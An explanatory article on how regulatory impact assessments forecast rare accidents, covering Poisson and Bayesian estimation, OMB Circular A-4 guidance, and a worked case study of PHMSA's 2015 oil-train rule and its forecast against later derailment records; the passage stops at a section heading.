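# Forecasting Rare Accidents in Regulatory Impact Assessments, from Oil Trains to Frontier AI

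## How an impact assessment forecasts accidents

A regulatory impact assessment (RIA) is the analysis of costs and benefits that a government body publishes with a proposed or final rule. US agencies call it a regulatory impact analysis. The benefit of a safety rule comes mostly from the accidents it prevents, so analysts have to estimate how many accidents would happen without the rule and how bad they would be. The baseline is what they expect to happen without the rule.

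The baseline is easy to estimate for common accidents. A large country has thousands of road deaths a year, and last year's total is a fair guide to next year's. The baseline is harder to estimate for accidents that have happened a few times, once, or never, such as an oil train burning in a town, an airliner's fuel tank exploding, or a deepwater well blowing out. Frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, now pose the same difficulty with an even shorter record.

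The baseline is a forecast of what would happen without the new rule, so it has to account for companies replacing old equipment, traffic growing or shrinking, and other rules taking effect. An analyst who credits the new rule with improvements that were coming anyway overstates its benefit. Once the government adopts the rule, nobody can observe the baseline. If there are few accidents in the following years, the rule may have worked, but traffic may also have fallen, the forecast may have been too high, or people may have been lucky.

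### The basic equation

Nearly every forecast of this kind comes down to one multiplication:

baseline loss = accident rate × projected exposure × average loss per accident

The accident rate is the number of past accidents divided by exposure, the amount of activity in which they could have occurred, such as carloads shipped, hours flown or wells drilled. The benefit of the rule is the share of the baseline loss that it prevents.

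In an invented example, trucks carrying a toxic gas made 2 million trips in a country over ten years and had four serious accidents, which cost an average of $20 million each. The rate is 2 accidents per million trips. If the trucks will make 3 million trips in the next ten years, the analyst expects 6 accidents and a baseline loss of $120 million. A rule that prevents 40 percent of that loss has a benefit of $48 million and leaves a loss of $72 million.

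Each factor involves a judgment that is easy to miss. A rate per trip misleads if trips are getting longer, because a rate per mile would give a higher forecast from the same four accidents. The exposure is itself a forecast, usually an economic one, which safety engineers cannot vouch for. The average loss comes from only four events, too few to estimate it well when losses have a heavy tail, meaning that the few largest make up much of the total.

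For that reason agencies often add a separate term for high-consequence events, accidents more severe than any in the record behind the ordinary forecast:

added loss = expected number of high-consequence events × loss in each

This term has the least evidence behind it. An analyst can take its value from a related industry or expert judgment, or use extreme value statistics to extrapolate it from the largest losses on record.

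An impact assessment uses two conversions to put losses on a common scale. One is discounting, which converts a future loss to its present value by dividing it by (1 + d)^t, where d is the annual discount rate and t is the number of years until the loss. An accident that will cost $100 million in twenty years counts as $67 million today at a discount rate of 2 percent and $26 million at 7 percent.

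The value of a statistical life is the total a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million.

### What US guidance asks

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, sets the standard for these analyses in its Circular A-4. Agencies cannot ignore the circular because OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the cost-benefit analysis of every significant rule before approving the rule.

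OMB issued the circular on September 17, 2003. John Graham, then head of OIRA, informed the President's Management Council in *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis* (2004) that it took effect for proposed rules on January 1, 2004 and for final rules a year later. The circular applied to "economically significant" rules, generally those that affected the economy by $100 million or more a year.

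OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) replaced the 2003 version and lowered the discount rate from 3 and 7 percent to 2 percent. OMB derived the new rate from the average real yield on ten-year Treasury securities over thirty years, 1.7 percent, plus 0.3 percentage points for a different measure of inflation. The circular also used the $200 million threshold from Executive Order 14094. The revision applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024 and to ordinary final rules from January 1, 2025, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023).

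In Executive Order 14192 of January 2025, the White House directed OMB to revoke the revision of Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 version, and OMB did so in a memorandum on February 12, 2025. The revision had applied to ordinary final rules for six weeks. President Trump also revoked Executive Order 14094, which had set the $200 million threshold (Economic Policy Institute, *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*). In April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought 2025) restored the 1992 text of the companion circular on federal programs. As of early July 2026, OMB's list of memoranda showed no further change to Circular A-4, so the 2003 text was still in force.

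The Environmental Protection Agency has instructed its staff to use a discount rate in line with the restored circular, according to *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* by EDGI, a group that tracks federal environmental data. A higher rate lowers the present value of preventing a rare disaster, because that benefit tends to arrive late.

The Department of Transportation, which regulates trains and aircraft, has its own procedure in addition to the circular. According to National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026), a rule in effect since May 27, 2026 requires the department's agencies either to analyze costs and benefits or to determine, with reasons, that the expected impact or the safety need makes the analysis unwarranted. An agency facing an urgent hazard can therefore skip the forecast.

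The 2003 and 2023 versions of OMB's guidance describe the same progression of methods for handling uncertain estimates. In the simplest, an analyst discusses the main uncertainties in words. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst varies the inputs to find "switch points", the values at which the rule stops being worth its cost. The most demanding method is to estimate a probability distribution for the whole result, which an analyst can do with Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing random values for the uncertain inputs. OMB required this last method in 2003 for rules with annual effects above $1 billion, but in 2023 asked for it only "when feasible and appropriate".

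In the 2023 text, OMB told agencies not to leave out an effect merely because its estimate is highly uncertain. It said worst-case figures are of limited use on their own because they do not show the distribution of outcomes, and it warned that bounds without a central estimate are likely to overstate benefits. It allowed agencies to present separate scenarios without saying how likely each one is when scientific uncertainty is too great for probabilities. But an agency that presents a disaster as a "high" scenario with no probability cannot include it in an expected value.

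The 2023 version also includes a way to account for risk aversion, the preference for a certain outcome over an uncertain one with the same average. Suppose a person has a 1 percent chance of losing half a year's income. The expected loss is 0.5 percent of income. Under OMB's formula and its default elasticity of 1.4, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises, the person would give up about 0.8 percent of income to eliminate the risk, or 1.6 times the expected loss. The correction is large for a disaster that ruins a few people and close to zero when insurance or a large population spreads the loss.

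None of this explains how to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (Legal Planet, 2022) calls this the blind spot of cost-benefit analysis, which works when analysts can quantify probabilities with reasonable confidence, and describes OMB's guidance since 2003 as vague about cases where they can't. The criticism concerned climate tipping points, but it also applies to industrial accidents, and the guidance it criticizes is now back in force. The problem also appears in a small way in OMB's primer for agencies, *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, which introduces uncertainty at step nine, after analysts have quantified, monetized and discounted everything, even though a count of only a handful of accidents is uncertain from the start.

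### Statistics for a handful of accidents

If accidents are independent and occur at a known average rate, their number in a period follows the Poisson distribution. When the expected number is m, the probability of exactly k accidents is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. Suppose that the true expected number for the gas trucks was 4 per decade. The probability of exactly four accidents is then only 20 percent. The probability of one or none is 9 percent, and of eight or more, 5 percent. A decade with double the usual number of accidents needs no explanation beyond chance.

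This is a problem for regulators, who tend to start writing a rule after a run of accidents. If twenty trades each have an expected number of four accidents per decade, on average one of them will have eight or more in a decade by luck alone. A regulator who picks out that trade and divides its accidents by its exposure will get at least twice the true rate, and the count will probably fall afterwards with or without a rule.

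In practice, the analyst doesn't know m and has to infer it from the count. For four accidents, the exact 95 percent interval for m runs from 1.09 to 10.24. If m were 1.09, four or more accidents would happen only 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were 10.24, four or fewer would be equally rare. For a count of n, a spreadsheet can calculate the lower limit as half the 2.5 percent point of a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, and the upper limit as half the 97.5 percent point of one with 2n + 2.

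Dividing by 2 million trips gives a rate between 0.5 and 5.1 accidents per million trips, with the upper bound more than nine times the lower. This interval holds only if the accidents were independent and the rate was steady. If one bad contractor caused three of the four accidents, the real uncertainty is greater.

Now suppose that none of the four accidents released gas into a town. The observed rate of that disaster is zero, but nobody would put zero in a forecast. The "rule of three" gives an upper limit. The probability of no events is P(0) = e^(−m), and the limit is the m at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

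e^(−m) = 0.05, so m = −ln(0.05) = 2.996, or about 3

Any larger m would have made the clean record even less likely. With no disasters in 2 million trips, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is 3 per 2 million trips, or 1.5 per million. At that rate, the expected number of disasters over the next 3 million trips is 4.5. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, and few people in the industry would believe it, but 2 million trips without a disaster are too few to rule it out.

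To get an estimate rather than a limit, the analyst has to bring in something besides the record. Bayesian statistics does this with a prior, a distribution that expresses what the analyst believed about the rate beforehand. For Poisson counts the convenient choice is a gamma distribution with two parameters, a and b, which behaves like an earlier record of a accidents in b units of exposure. After n accidents in exposure N the analyst adds the two records together:

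estimated rate = (a + n) / (b + N)

If an analyst estimates from experience with a similar gas that there is 1 accident per million trips, and gives this the same weight as two accidents in 2 million trips, the estimate for the gas trucks becomes (2 + 4) / (2 + 2) = 1.5 per million. This is halfway between the rate for the similar gas and the trucks' own rate. The 95 percent range narrows to between 0.6 and 2.9 per million, but this is an improvement only if the other gas really is similar.

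When a type of disaster has never happened, the forecast depends mostly on the prior. Suppose 2 million trips have passed without a disaster, and an analyst takes as the prior another country's record of one disaster in 10 million trips. The estimated rate is 1 / (10 + 2), or 0.083 per million trips, which gives 0.25 expected disasters over the next 3 million trips and a 20 percent chance of at least one. An analyst with no outside information would commonly use the Jeffreys prior, which is equivalent to having seen half a disaster in zero trips. The estimated rate is then 0.5 / (0 + 2), or 0.25 per million trips, which gives 0.75 expected disasters, three times as many, and a 37 percent chance of at least one.

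The number of accidents that occur can differ from the expected number. The right way to check a forecast against the actual count is with a prediction interval, a range that should contain the future count with a stated probability. It is wider than the interval for the rate because it accounts for chance variation in the future count as well as uncertainty about the rate.

Return to the four ordinary accidents, with the Jeffreys prior. The expected number over the next 3 million trips lies between 2.0 and 14.3 with 95 percent probability. The 95 percent prediction interval for the count runs from 1 to 16. The variance, a measure of spread, has two parts that simply add up: 6.75 from Poisson chance and about 10.1 from uncertainty about the rate. (The distribution of the count that results is the negative binomial, which most spreadsheets can calculate.)

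More data reduces uncertainty about the accident rate, but the number of accidents still varies by chance. With 400 accidents in 200 million trips instead of four in 2 million, the interval for the expected number in the next 3 million trips would shrink to between 5.4 and 6.6, yet the actual count could still easily be 2 or 11. So if an agency expects six accidents, a count of eleven doesn't necessarily mean the forecast was wrong, and a count of two doesn't prove that a rule worked.

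### Three meanings of "low" and "high"

Most impact assessments give a low and a high figure. These can be the limits of a statistical range, which is how readers tend to interpret them. They can also be forecasts under different assumptions about activity, with the accident rate held fixed, or one forecast that leaves out a disaster and another that includes it. Statistical limits automatically come with a probability, but the figures in the other two cases are scenarios, which have a probability only if the analyst assigns one.

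The gas truck example shows how much the three can differ. The record is the same throughout, with four accidents in 2 million trips, $20 million each and no disaster, and the central forecast is always six accidents and $120 million. For activity, suppose the trade might shrink to 1.5 million trips in the decade or grow to 5 million. For the disaster, suppose the analyst adds a single release of gas into a town, costing $1 billion. All amounts are undiscounted.

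| What "low" and "high" mean | Ordinary accidents expected in the decade | Baseline loss | Benefit if the rule prevents 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical limits on the rate (95%) | 1.6 to 15.4 | $33 million to $307 million | $13 million to $123 million |
| Fewer or more trips | 3 to 10 | $60 million to $200 million | $24 million to $80 million |
| Disaster left out or included | 6 in both | $120 million to $1,120 million | $48 million to $448 million |

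If the rule costs $100 million, three agencies can each do the arithmetic correctly and reach different results. An agency that varies only the traffic finds that the benefit is less than the cost at both ends of the range, and may conclude that the result is robust. An agency that uses statistical limits finds that the benefit might just cover the cost. An agency that includes the disaster in its high scenario finds that the benefit in that scenario is more than four times the cost.

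Multiplying the highest accident rate by the highest traffic gives 25.6 accidents, and including the disaster raises the loss above $1.5 billion. The lowest rate and lowest traffic give less than one accident and a loss of $16 million. No one can assign a probability to this range, but all the bad assumptions are less likely to come true together than any one of them alone. A Monte Carlo simulation avoids stacking the extremes by drawing each input separately. It can use a triangular distribution, for example, which needs only a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum, though analysts still have to choose those values.

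The choice matters most for the disaster. An analyst can multiply the cost of a disaster by the expected number of disasters, instead of adding one disaster to the high scenario. The borrowed foreign record gives 0.25 expected disasters, which adds $250 million to the baseline loss. The Jeffreys prior adds $750 million, and the rule-of-three limit would add $4.5 billion if it were used as an estimate. If the regulation also prevents 40 percent of disasters, even the smallest of these additions raises its benefit from $48 million to $148 million, so it passes the test it had failed.

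## Oil trains: how the US forecast 20 years of derailments

US railroads carried 10,800 carloads of crude oil in 2009 and more than 400,000 in 2013. Oil production was growing fast, especially in the Bakken region of North Dakota, and most Bakken oil left by train. Shipments of ethanol, which is also flammable, rose from about 292,000 carloads in 2008 to 409,000 in 2011. Much of this traffic moved in unit trains, which carry a single commodity, typically in 80 to 100 tank cars.

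On July 6, 2013, an unattended oil train rolled downhill into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and derailed. The fires and explosions killed 47 people, badly damaged the town center and forced about 2,000 people to leave. The economic losses exceeded $1 billion, but the railroad had only $25 million of liability insurance, and it declared bankruptcy.

Two months later the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the Department of Transportation agency that regulates shipments of dangerous goods, asked for public comment on new rules for such trains. It proposed a rule on August 1, 2014, and published the final version on May 8, 2015. The rule limited speeds, required stronger tank cars and called for electronically controlled brakes, which engage on every car at once rather than one after another as a change in air pressure travels down the train. To estimate the rule's benefits,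 PHMSA had to forecast derailments from 2015 to 2034 and decide how many of them might resemble Lac-Mégantic.

### The record and the draft forecast

The proposed rule, PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials* (2014), lists 13 major US accidents with crude oil or ethanol trains between 2006 and May 2014, which together released 3.3 million gallons. Spills ranged from 5,000 gallons at LaSalle, Colorado, to 835,000 gallons at Arcadia, Ohio. Four of the 13 accounted for 73 percent of the volume, so spill sizes had a heavy tail even among these ordinary accidents. A 2009 derailment near Rockford, Illinois, killed a passenger in a car waiting at a crossing, but none of the 13 accidents was nearly as severe as Lac-Mégantic.

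PHMSA was mainly concerned about the rise in oil train accidents. It counted no mainline accidents involving crude oil in 2010, five in 2013, and five more by the time it proposed the rule. Over the same decade, rail accidents of all kinds had fallen by 43 percent. PHMSA concluded that oil trains were becoming more dangerous to the public because there were so many more of them.

The draft forecast combined a projection of carloads with a derailment rate that fell every year. Bose (2014), in *Hazardous Materials*, a comment on the proposal, reproduced the yearly table from the draft analysis and calculated the rate for each year. These are some of the rows:

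| Year | Carloads of crude oil and ethanol | Mainline derailments per 100,000 carloads | Expected derailments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 898,500 | 1.60 | 14.36 |
| 2020 | 971,605 | 1.36 | 13.19 |
| 2025 | 934,230 | 1.12 | 10.43 |
| 2030 | 829,771 | 0.87 | 7.26 |
| 2034 | 755,613 | 0.68 | 5.16 |
| All 20 years | 17.9 million | 1.16 | 207.36 |

The forecast derailment rate falls by about 4.4 percent a year, or 57 percent over the period. If PHMSA had held the rate at its 2015 level, it would have forecast 286 derailments for the same carloads instead of 207. The draft's baseline therefore included a large improvement in railroad safety that PHMSA expected without the rule, as a baseline should.

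PHMSA estimated that the 207 derailments would cause $4.5 billion of damage, or about $22 million each. This estimate depended heavily on the draft's assumption of $300 in damage for every gallon released. Bose pointed out that the recorded damage in 40 mainline derailments since 2006 totaled $47 million, which is $14 a gallon and $1.18 million per derailment. At that average, the 207 derailments would cost about $245 million, less than a tenth of PHMSA's estimate.

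Bose wrote that the $300 came from the Lac-Mégantic disaster in Canada and inflated the cost of ordinary spills. If so, the disaster affected the low estimate as well as the high one. But $14 a gallon was probably too low. It covered lost cargo, damage to the railroad and other property, emergency response and cleanup, but not deaths, lost business or evacuations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Department of Transportation* (2015) that PHMSA collected only some of the information on total damages and checked it inconsistently.

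PHMSA's high estimate also included ten "higher consequence" events over the twenty years, which the low estimate left out. Nine would each cause more than $1.15 billion in environmental damage, deaths and injuries, and one would cause more than $5.75 billion. In the worst event, a train would derail in a much more crowded place than Lac-Mégantic and could kill over 200 people, at a cost of about $6 billion. The $5.75 billion is exactly five times the $1.15 billion, and five times the death toll at Lac-Mégantic is 235.

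The ten events add at least $16.1 billion to the $4.5 billion from ordinary derailments, so they make up almost four fifths of the damage in the high case. PHMSA did not say how likely this ten-event scenario was.

Even so, all nine combinations of tank car standards and speed limits that PHMSA compared cost more than the low estimate of their benefits, and seven cost more than the high estimate. The other two combined the strongest tank car with a 40 mph limit in certain cities. The cheaper of these cost $3,163 million and had estimated benefits of between $1,269 million and $3,747 million.

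### What critics said about the forecast

Bose, an economist at Alma College, submitted his comment through the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University that often criticizes regulation. His main objection was that no US accident had ever done damage on the scale of the ten added events. The center said in its summary of the comment, *Hazardous Materials*, that the economic case for the rule depended on these events. Bose argued that PHMSA had treated one foreign accident as if accidents like it would happen regularly in the United States.

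The objection is correct about the US record, since none of the 40 derailments behind Bose's cost figures was a disaster. But 40 derailments were too few to rule out ten disasters in 207 future derailments. By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper limit on the share of derailments that become disasters is 3 in 40, which would mean about 16 disasters in 207 derailments.

The record did not support ten as a best guess either. The Jeffreys prior, which adds half a disaster to the record, gives 0.5 / 40 × 207, or 2.6 disasters. If PHMSA had counted Lac-Mégantic as one disaster in 41 derailments, the estimate would have been about 5. That is probably too high, because it includes the Canadian disaster but not the Canadian derailments that did not become disasters. Lac-Mégantic also helped prompt the rule, so including it biases the estimate upward.

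Another reason for caution was that some of the risk of a second Lac-Mégantic should have disappeared from the baseline before PHMSA's rule took effect. The train at Lac-Mégantic ran away because nobody had secured it properly or stayed with it. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railroad operations, had issued an emergency order on securing trains in August 2013 and was preparing a separate rule. But a unit train can derail in a town without running away, and the causes of the US accidents included broken rails, a washout and a collision.

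PHMSA responded to this objection by cutting the number. The final analysis assumed between one and five high-consequence events, with two as the most likely number. When the agency revisited the analysis in 2017, critics still thought two was too many. In *Electronically Controlled Pneumatic Braking* (2017), PHMSA agreed that the number was highly uncertain but kept two as its central assumption because the critics had offered no data for a different one. This reply is weak because PHMSA had little data for its own number, and its critics could not be expected to provide data on accidents that had not happened.

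Bose also objected that PHMSA had counted Canadian accidents without counting Canadian shipments. An appendix to the draft analysis included Lac-Mégantic and a derailment at Gainford, Alberta, but used only American carloads, which overstates the accident rate. By Bose's figures, there were five crude oil accidents in 434,000 carloads in 2013 if Lac-Mégantic is included and four if it isn't, so including it raised that year's rate by a quarter.

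PHMSA described the low estimate in both versions as based on the US safety record. In the final rule, it took the accident counts from US incident databases and the carloads from a sample of US shipping records. This answers the objection for ordinary derailments but not for high-consequence events, because the only example was Canadian and PHMSA was forecasting more of them from US carloads.

The critics' other statistical argument was that oil trains were already getting safer. Bose compared one crude oil accident in 10,800 carloads in 2009 with five in 434,000 in 2013, an 88 percent drop in the accident rate while shipments grew about fortyfold. He concluded that accidents had increased because traffic had grown, not because trains had become more dangerous, and that PHMSA was trying to solve a problem that did not exist.

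A rate based on a single accident is weak evidence. Even if the true rate had been the same in both years, there would have been a 14 percent chance of at least one of the six accidents falling in 2009. Bose also made the comparison from 2008, when there were two accidents in 9,500 carloads. Chance would produce a difference that large only about 1 percent of the time, which is better evidence of a decline, though he was free to choose the starting year.

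The decline in the derailment rate also matters less than Bose suggested. The damage depends on the number of derailments, and forty times the traffic at an eighth of the rate still means five times as many accidents. PHMSA relied on this in the final rule, arguing that more trains and more accidents had raised the likelihood of a catastrophe. Bose cited the draft forecast as evidence that the rule was unnecessary, but that forecast included 207 derailments even though it assumed that the rate would keep falling.

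His argument about causes was stronger. Investigators had not yet determined the cause of eight of the ten most recent accidents in the draft analysis. A stronger tank car reduces the damage from a derailment whatever the cause, but better brakes or lower speeds help more in some derailments than in others. Without knowing the causes, PHMSA could not be sure how much of the forecast damage its rule would prevent.

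Bose and PHMSA also disagreed about whether railroads were already paying for the risk. Large railroads usually cover the first $25 million to $50 million of losses themselves and can buy up to $1 billion of insurance per accident. Bose calculated that even at PHMSA's figure of $300 a gallon, an average derailment would cost $25 million, which the railroads could afford. PHMSA agreed that $1 billion would cover the vast majority of accidents but said it would not cover some of the worst. Its argument that the market had failed therefore relied partly on the same rare events as its high estimate.

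### The final forecast, step by step

PHMSA recalculated the derailment rate for the final rule. It divided five years of derailments by five years of carloads and got 0.010636 derailments per thousand carloads. It left out 2014 accidents because some of the data was still preliminary. The new rate was a third lower than the draft's rate for 2015, 0.01598 per thousand.

The projected traffic went the other way. PHMSA now expected 1,119,000 carloads in 2015, a quarter more than in the draft. The number of derailments was then

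0.010636 per thousand carloads × 1,119 thousand carloads = 11.9

The higher traffic alone would have raised the draft's 14.4 derailments to 17.9, but the lower rate brought the number down to 11.9. If the true average was 11.9, chance could easily have produced anywhere from 6 to 19 derailments in the year.

The higher traffic forecast came from the industry. According to PHMSA (2015), the crude oil projection in the final rule was taken from a report that the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, wrote for the Railway Supply Institute, a trade association. The institute's tank car committee had also hired Brattle to review PHMSA's draft analysis, and Brattle's review was published as Neels and Berkman (2014), *A Review of the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration's Draft Regulatory Impact Analysis*. PHMSA later said that commenters had asked it to use an industry forecast significantly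 higher than its own.

The forecast the industry asked for implied more accidents, but it also raised the estimated cost of the rule, because more carloads mean more tank cars to rebuild and more trains to equip with new brakes. It also made the estimate of future accidents depend on a consultant's view of oil production, pipeline construction and prices, since oil shipments in 2034 would depend mostly on those.

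The next step was to turn derailments into dollars. PHMSA multiplied the number of derailments by the average spill and by $200 a gallon, down from $300 in the draft, and then added the value of the expected deaths and injuries. Bose's totals for the 40 earlier derailments imply an average spill of about 84,000 gallons. With that figure the calculation for 2015 is

11.9 derailments × 84,000 gallons × $200 = $200 million

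Twenty years like this would cost about $4.0 billion. This estimate is rough because traffic and derailments would change from year to year, but it is close to PHMSA's own. In the final rule, the agency expected more than $4.1 billion in undiscounted damage over twenty years if safety remained similar to its 2006–2013 record.

This total is close to the draft's $4.5 billion, even though PHMSA had changed all the inputs. It raised the traffic forecast and lowered the derailment rate and the price per gallon.

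### Simulating the disasters

The low estimate in the final rule again included no high-consequence events. For the high estimate, PHMSA replaced the draft's ten events with a Monte Carlo simulation that drew the number of events from a triangular distribution with a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 2 and a maximum of 5.

The graph of this distribution rises in a straight line from 1 to a peak at 2 and then falls in a straight line to 5. The peak is not the average, because the right side of the triangle is longer. The average is the sum of the three values divided by three:

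(1 + 2 + 5) / 3 = 2.67

A spreadsheet can draw from the distribution by generating a random number u between 0 and 1 and converting it into a number of events x:

x = 1 + 2√u, if u is 0.25 or less

x = 5 − √(12(1 − u)), if u is more than 0.25

A u of 0.10 gives 1.6 events, 0.50 gives 2.6 and 0.95 gives 4.2. The formula can give fractions of an event, so an analyst who wants whole numbers has to round. PHMSA also varied how severe the events were. Each run of such a simulation combines a number of events with their costs to produce one possible total cost for the twenty years. After many runs, the analyst sorts the totals and reads off the percentiles.

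PHMSA used the 95th percentile as its high estimate, the total that only one run in twenty exceeds. It reported that damage from high-consequence events could reach $12.6 billion before discounting, compared with the $4.1 billion from the historical record.

The wording leaves some doubt about whether the $12.6 billion includes the $4.1 billion, but PHMSA's benefit estimates suggest that it does not. The estimated benefit of rebuilding existing tank cars is 4.0 times as large in the high case as in the low case, and the benefit for new tank cars is 4.1 times as large. Total damage would also be 4.1 times as large if the $12.6 billion is added to the $4.1 billion, but only 3.1 times as large if the $12.6 billion already includes it.

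If the $12.6 billion is for high-consequence events alone, PHMSA must have assumed that some of them would be much worse than Lac-Mégantic. Even five events, the maximum, would have to cost an average of $2.5 billion to reach that total, compared with $1.6 billion for the ten events in the draft. So the final analysis had far fewer disasters but allowed for more expensive ones, and the total cost fell by a smaller proportion than the number of events.

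The simulation was an improvement because its high estimate had a stated probability. But that probability depends on the three values that PHMSA chose for the triangle, and the minimum of 1 is hard to defend. It means that every run contains at least one disaster, although the US had never had one. The triangle excludes both zero high-consequence events and six or more, but a Poisson distribution with the same average of 2.67 would give these outcomes probabilities of 7 percent and 5 percent over twenty years.

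The low estimate assumes no disasters, but the high estimate is a percentile from a simulation in which the minimum makes disasters certain. The two figures are therefore not the 5th and 95th percentiles of one distribution.

### Whether the rule paid for itself

PHMSA compared the benefits and costs of each part of the rule over twenty years, discounted at 7 percent:

| Requirement | Low benefit (no disasters) | High benefit (95th percentile) | Cost |
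|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mph limit in certain cities for older tank cars | $56 million | $242 million | $180 million |
| Advanced brakes | $470 million | $1,114 million | $492 million |
| Rebuilding or retiring existing tank cars | $426 million | $1,706 million | $1,747 million |
| Stronger new tank cars | $24 million | $97 million | $35 million |
| Whole rule | $912 million | $2,905 million | $2,482 million |

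The total benefits are smaller than the sum of the rows because some requirements would prevent the same damage. The total cost also includes $28 million for choosing safer routes and testing the oil, but PHMSA did not estimate the benefits of either measure.

In the low case, every requirement costs more than it is worth, and the rule as a whole has a net cost of $1,570 million. In the high case, the rule has a net benefit of $423 million, but rebuilding the existing tank cars, which accounts for 70 percent of the cost, still has a net cost of $41 million. American Action Forum's *Regulation Review* noted when the rule appeared that it had net benefits only if it prevented high-consequence events.

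Preventing ordinary derailments could not have justified the rule by itself. PHMSA calculated that the routing requirement, which cost $8.8 million, would break even if it reduced the risk by 0.41 percent. That implies a baseline loss from ordinary derailments of $8.8 million / 0.0041, or about $2.1 billion after discounting. The whole rule cost $2.5 billion, so even if it had prevented all of that damage, it would have needed some other benefit to cover its cost, such as the fuel and maintenance savings that PHMSA expected from the new brakes.

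The choice of discount rate also affected the result for the brakes. At 7 percent, the low estimate of their benefit was $22 million less than their cost. At 3 percent, the other rate in OMB's guidance at the time, that estimate was $712 million and the cost was $579 million, so the benefit exceeded the cost even with no disasters. A lower discount rate favors the brakes because the railroads would pay for them early and collect the benefits over many years.

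The 95th percentile shows what happens if the country is unlucky. To decide whether a rule is worth its cost, the more useful figure is the average benefit, which includes the lucky outcomes as well. It is possible to estimate this roughly from the triangular distribution. Suppose that every high-consequence event costs the same and that the rule prevents the same share of the damage in each. The 95th percentile is then 4.2 events and the average is 2.67, or 63 percent of it. The high-consequence events add $1,993 million to the benefit at the 95th percentile, so on average they add about $1,260 million:

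$912 million + $1,260 million = $2,172 million

That is about $310 million less than the rule would cost. If the severity of the events varied, the average would usually be an even smaller share of the 95th percentile, and the shortfall would be larger. So on PHMSA's own assumptions about the number of disasters, the rule's average benefits were probably lower than its costs at the 7 percent rate. Someone who cared more about avoiding a catastrophe than about the average could still reasonably support the rule.

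GAO repeated the benefit and cost figures in its June 2015 report to Congress but did not test the forecast. Its job was to check whether PHMSA had followed the required procedures. The railroads and PHMSA kept arguing about the brakes, and in December 2015 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to redo that part of the analysis.

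## Oil trains: the forecast against the record

PHMSA had until December 2017 to redo its analysis of the brakes, and by then the first two years of its forecast were over. PHMSA counted 9 mainline derailments of crude oil and ethanol trains in 2015, when it had forecast 11.9, and 4 in 2016, when it had forecast 11.95. The table gives its figures since 2006, with the rate calculated from the carloads and derailments:

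| Year | Carloads of crude oil and ethanol | Mainline derailments | Derailments per 100,000 carloads | Gallons released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 144,238 | 5 | 3.47 | 520,155 |
| 2007 | 206,553 | 3 | 1.45 | 100,557 |
| 2008 | 301,636 | 3 | 0.99 | 93,333 |
| 2009 | 369,172 | 8 | 2.17 | 241,259 |
| 2010 | 446,639 | 3 | 0.67 | 81,793 |
| 2011 | 475,025 | 6 | 1.26 | 1,006,741 |
| 2012 | 607,014 | 6 | 0.99 | 354,785 |
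| 2013 | 828,760 | 6 | 0.72 | 945,458 |
| 2014 | 965,510 | 6 | 0.62 | 98,107 |
| 2015 | 1,013,851 | 9 | 0.89 | 722,524 |
| 2016 | 779,237 | 4 | 0.51 | 45,405 |

### Bad luck or a bad forecast

The count for 2015 is unremarkable. If the true average was 11.9, there was a 25 percent chance of 9 or fewer derailments. The count for 2016 is harder to put down to chance:

P(4 or fewer) = e^(−11.95) × (1 + 11.95 + 11.95²/2 + 11.95³/6 + 11.95⁴/24) = 0.008

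The 0.8 percent figure slightly overstates the evidence against the forecast, because it treats the accident rate as known when PHMSA had estimated it from 29 derailments between 2009 and 2013. Allowing for uncertainty in the rate with the Jeffreys prior gives a 95 percent prediction interval of 5 to 21 derailments for 2016, and a 1.7 percent chance of 4 or fewer. For the two years together, the forecast was 23.9 derailments and the count was 13. The chance of 13 or fewer is 1.2 percent if the rate is treated as known and about 4 percent if it is treated as uncertain. The forecast was probably too high, although two years are not much to judge it by.

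The forecast multiplied carloads by a rate, so either could have been wrong. Multiplying the forecast rate by the actual carloads separates the two errors:

| | 2015 | 2016 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast derailments | 11.9 | 11.95 | 23.9 |
| Forecast rate × actual carloads | 10.8 | 8.3 | 19.1 |
| Actual derailments | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Error from fewer carloads | 1.1 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Error from a lower rate | 1.8 | 4.3 | 6.1 |

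Lower traffic accounts for 44 percent of the error. Oil prices had fallen, and in 2016 railroads carried 31 percent fewer carloads than PHMSA had expected. The evidence that the accident rate was also lower than PHMSA assumed is weaker, because at the assumed rate the actual traffic would still have produced 13 or fewer derailments about 10 percent of the time.

Much of the error in the rate came from the choice of years. PHMSA's five-year window included 2009, which had by far the highest rate of the five, and left out 2014. From 2010 to 2014 there were 27 derailments in 3.32 million carloads, or 0.81 per 100,000, according to PHMSA's later counts. PHMSA would have predicted 9.1 derailments for 2015 if it had used that rate with the same traffic forecast. Applied to the actual traffic of both years, the rate gives 14.6, close to the 13 that happened.

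The amount spilled was even further below the forecast. PHMSA had assumed 83,602 gallons per derailment, which implied about 2 million gallons over the two years. The actual total was 768,000 gallons, and almost half of it came from one accident, the derailment of a crude oil train at Mount Carbon, West Virginia, in February 2015. Two more accidents of that size would have brought the total to about three quarters of the forecast, so the volume is weaker evidence of the forecast's quality than the number of derailments.

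### The two audits

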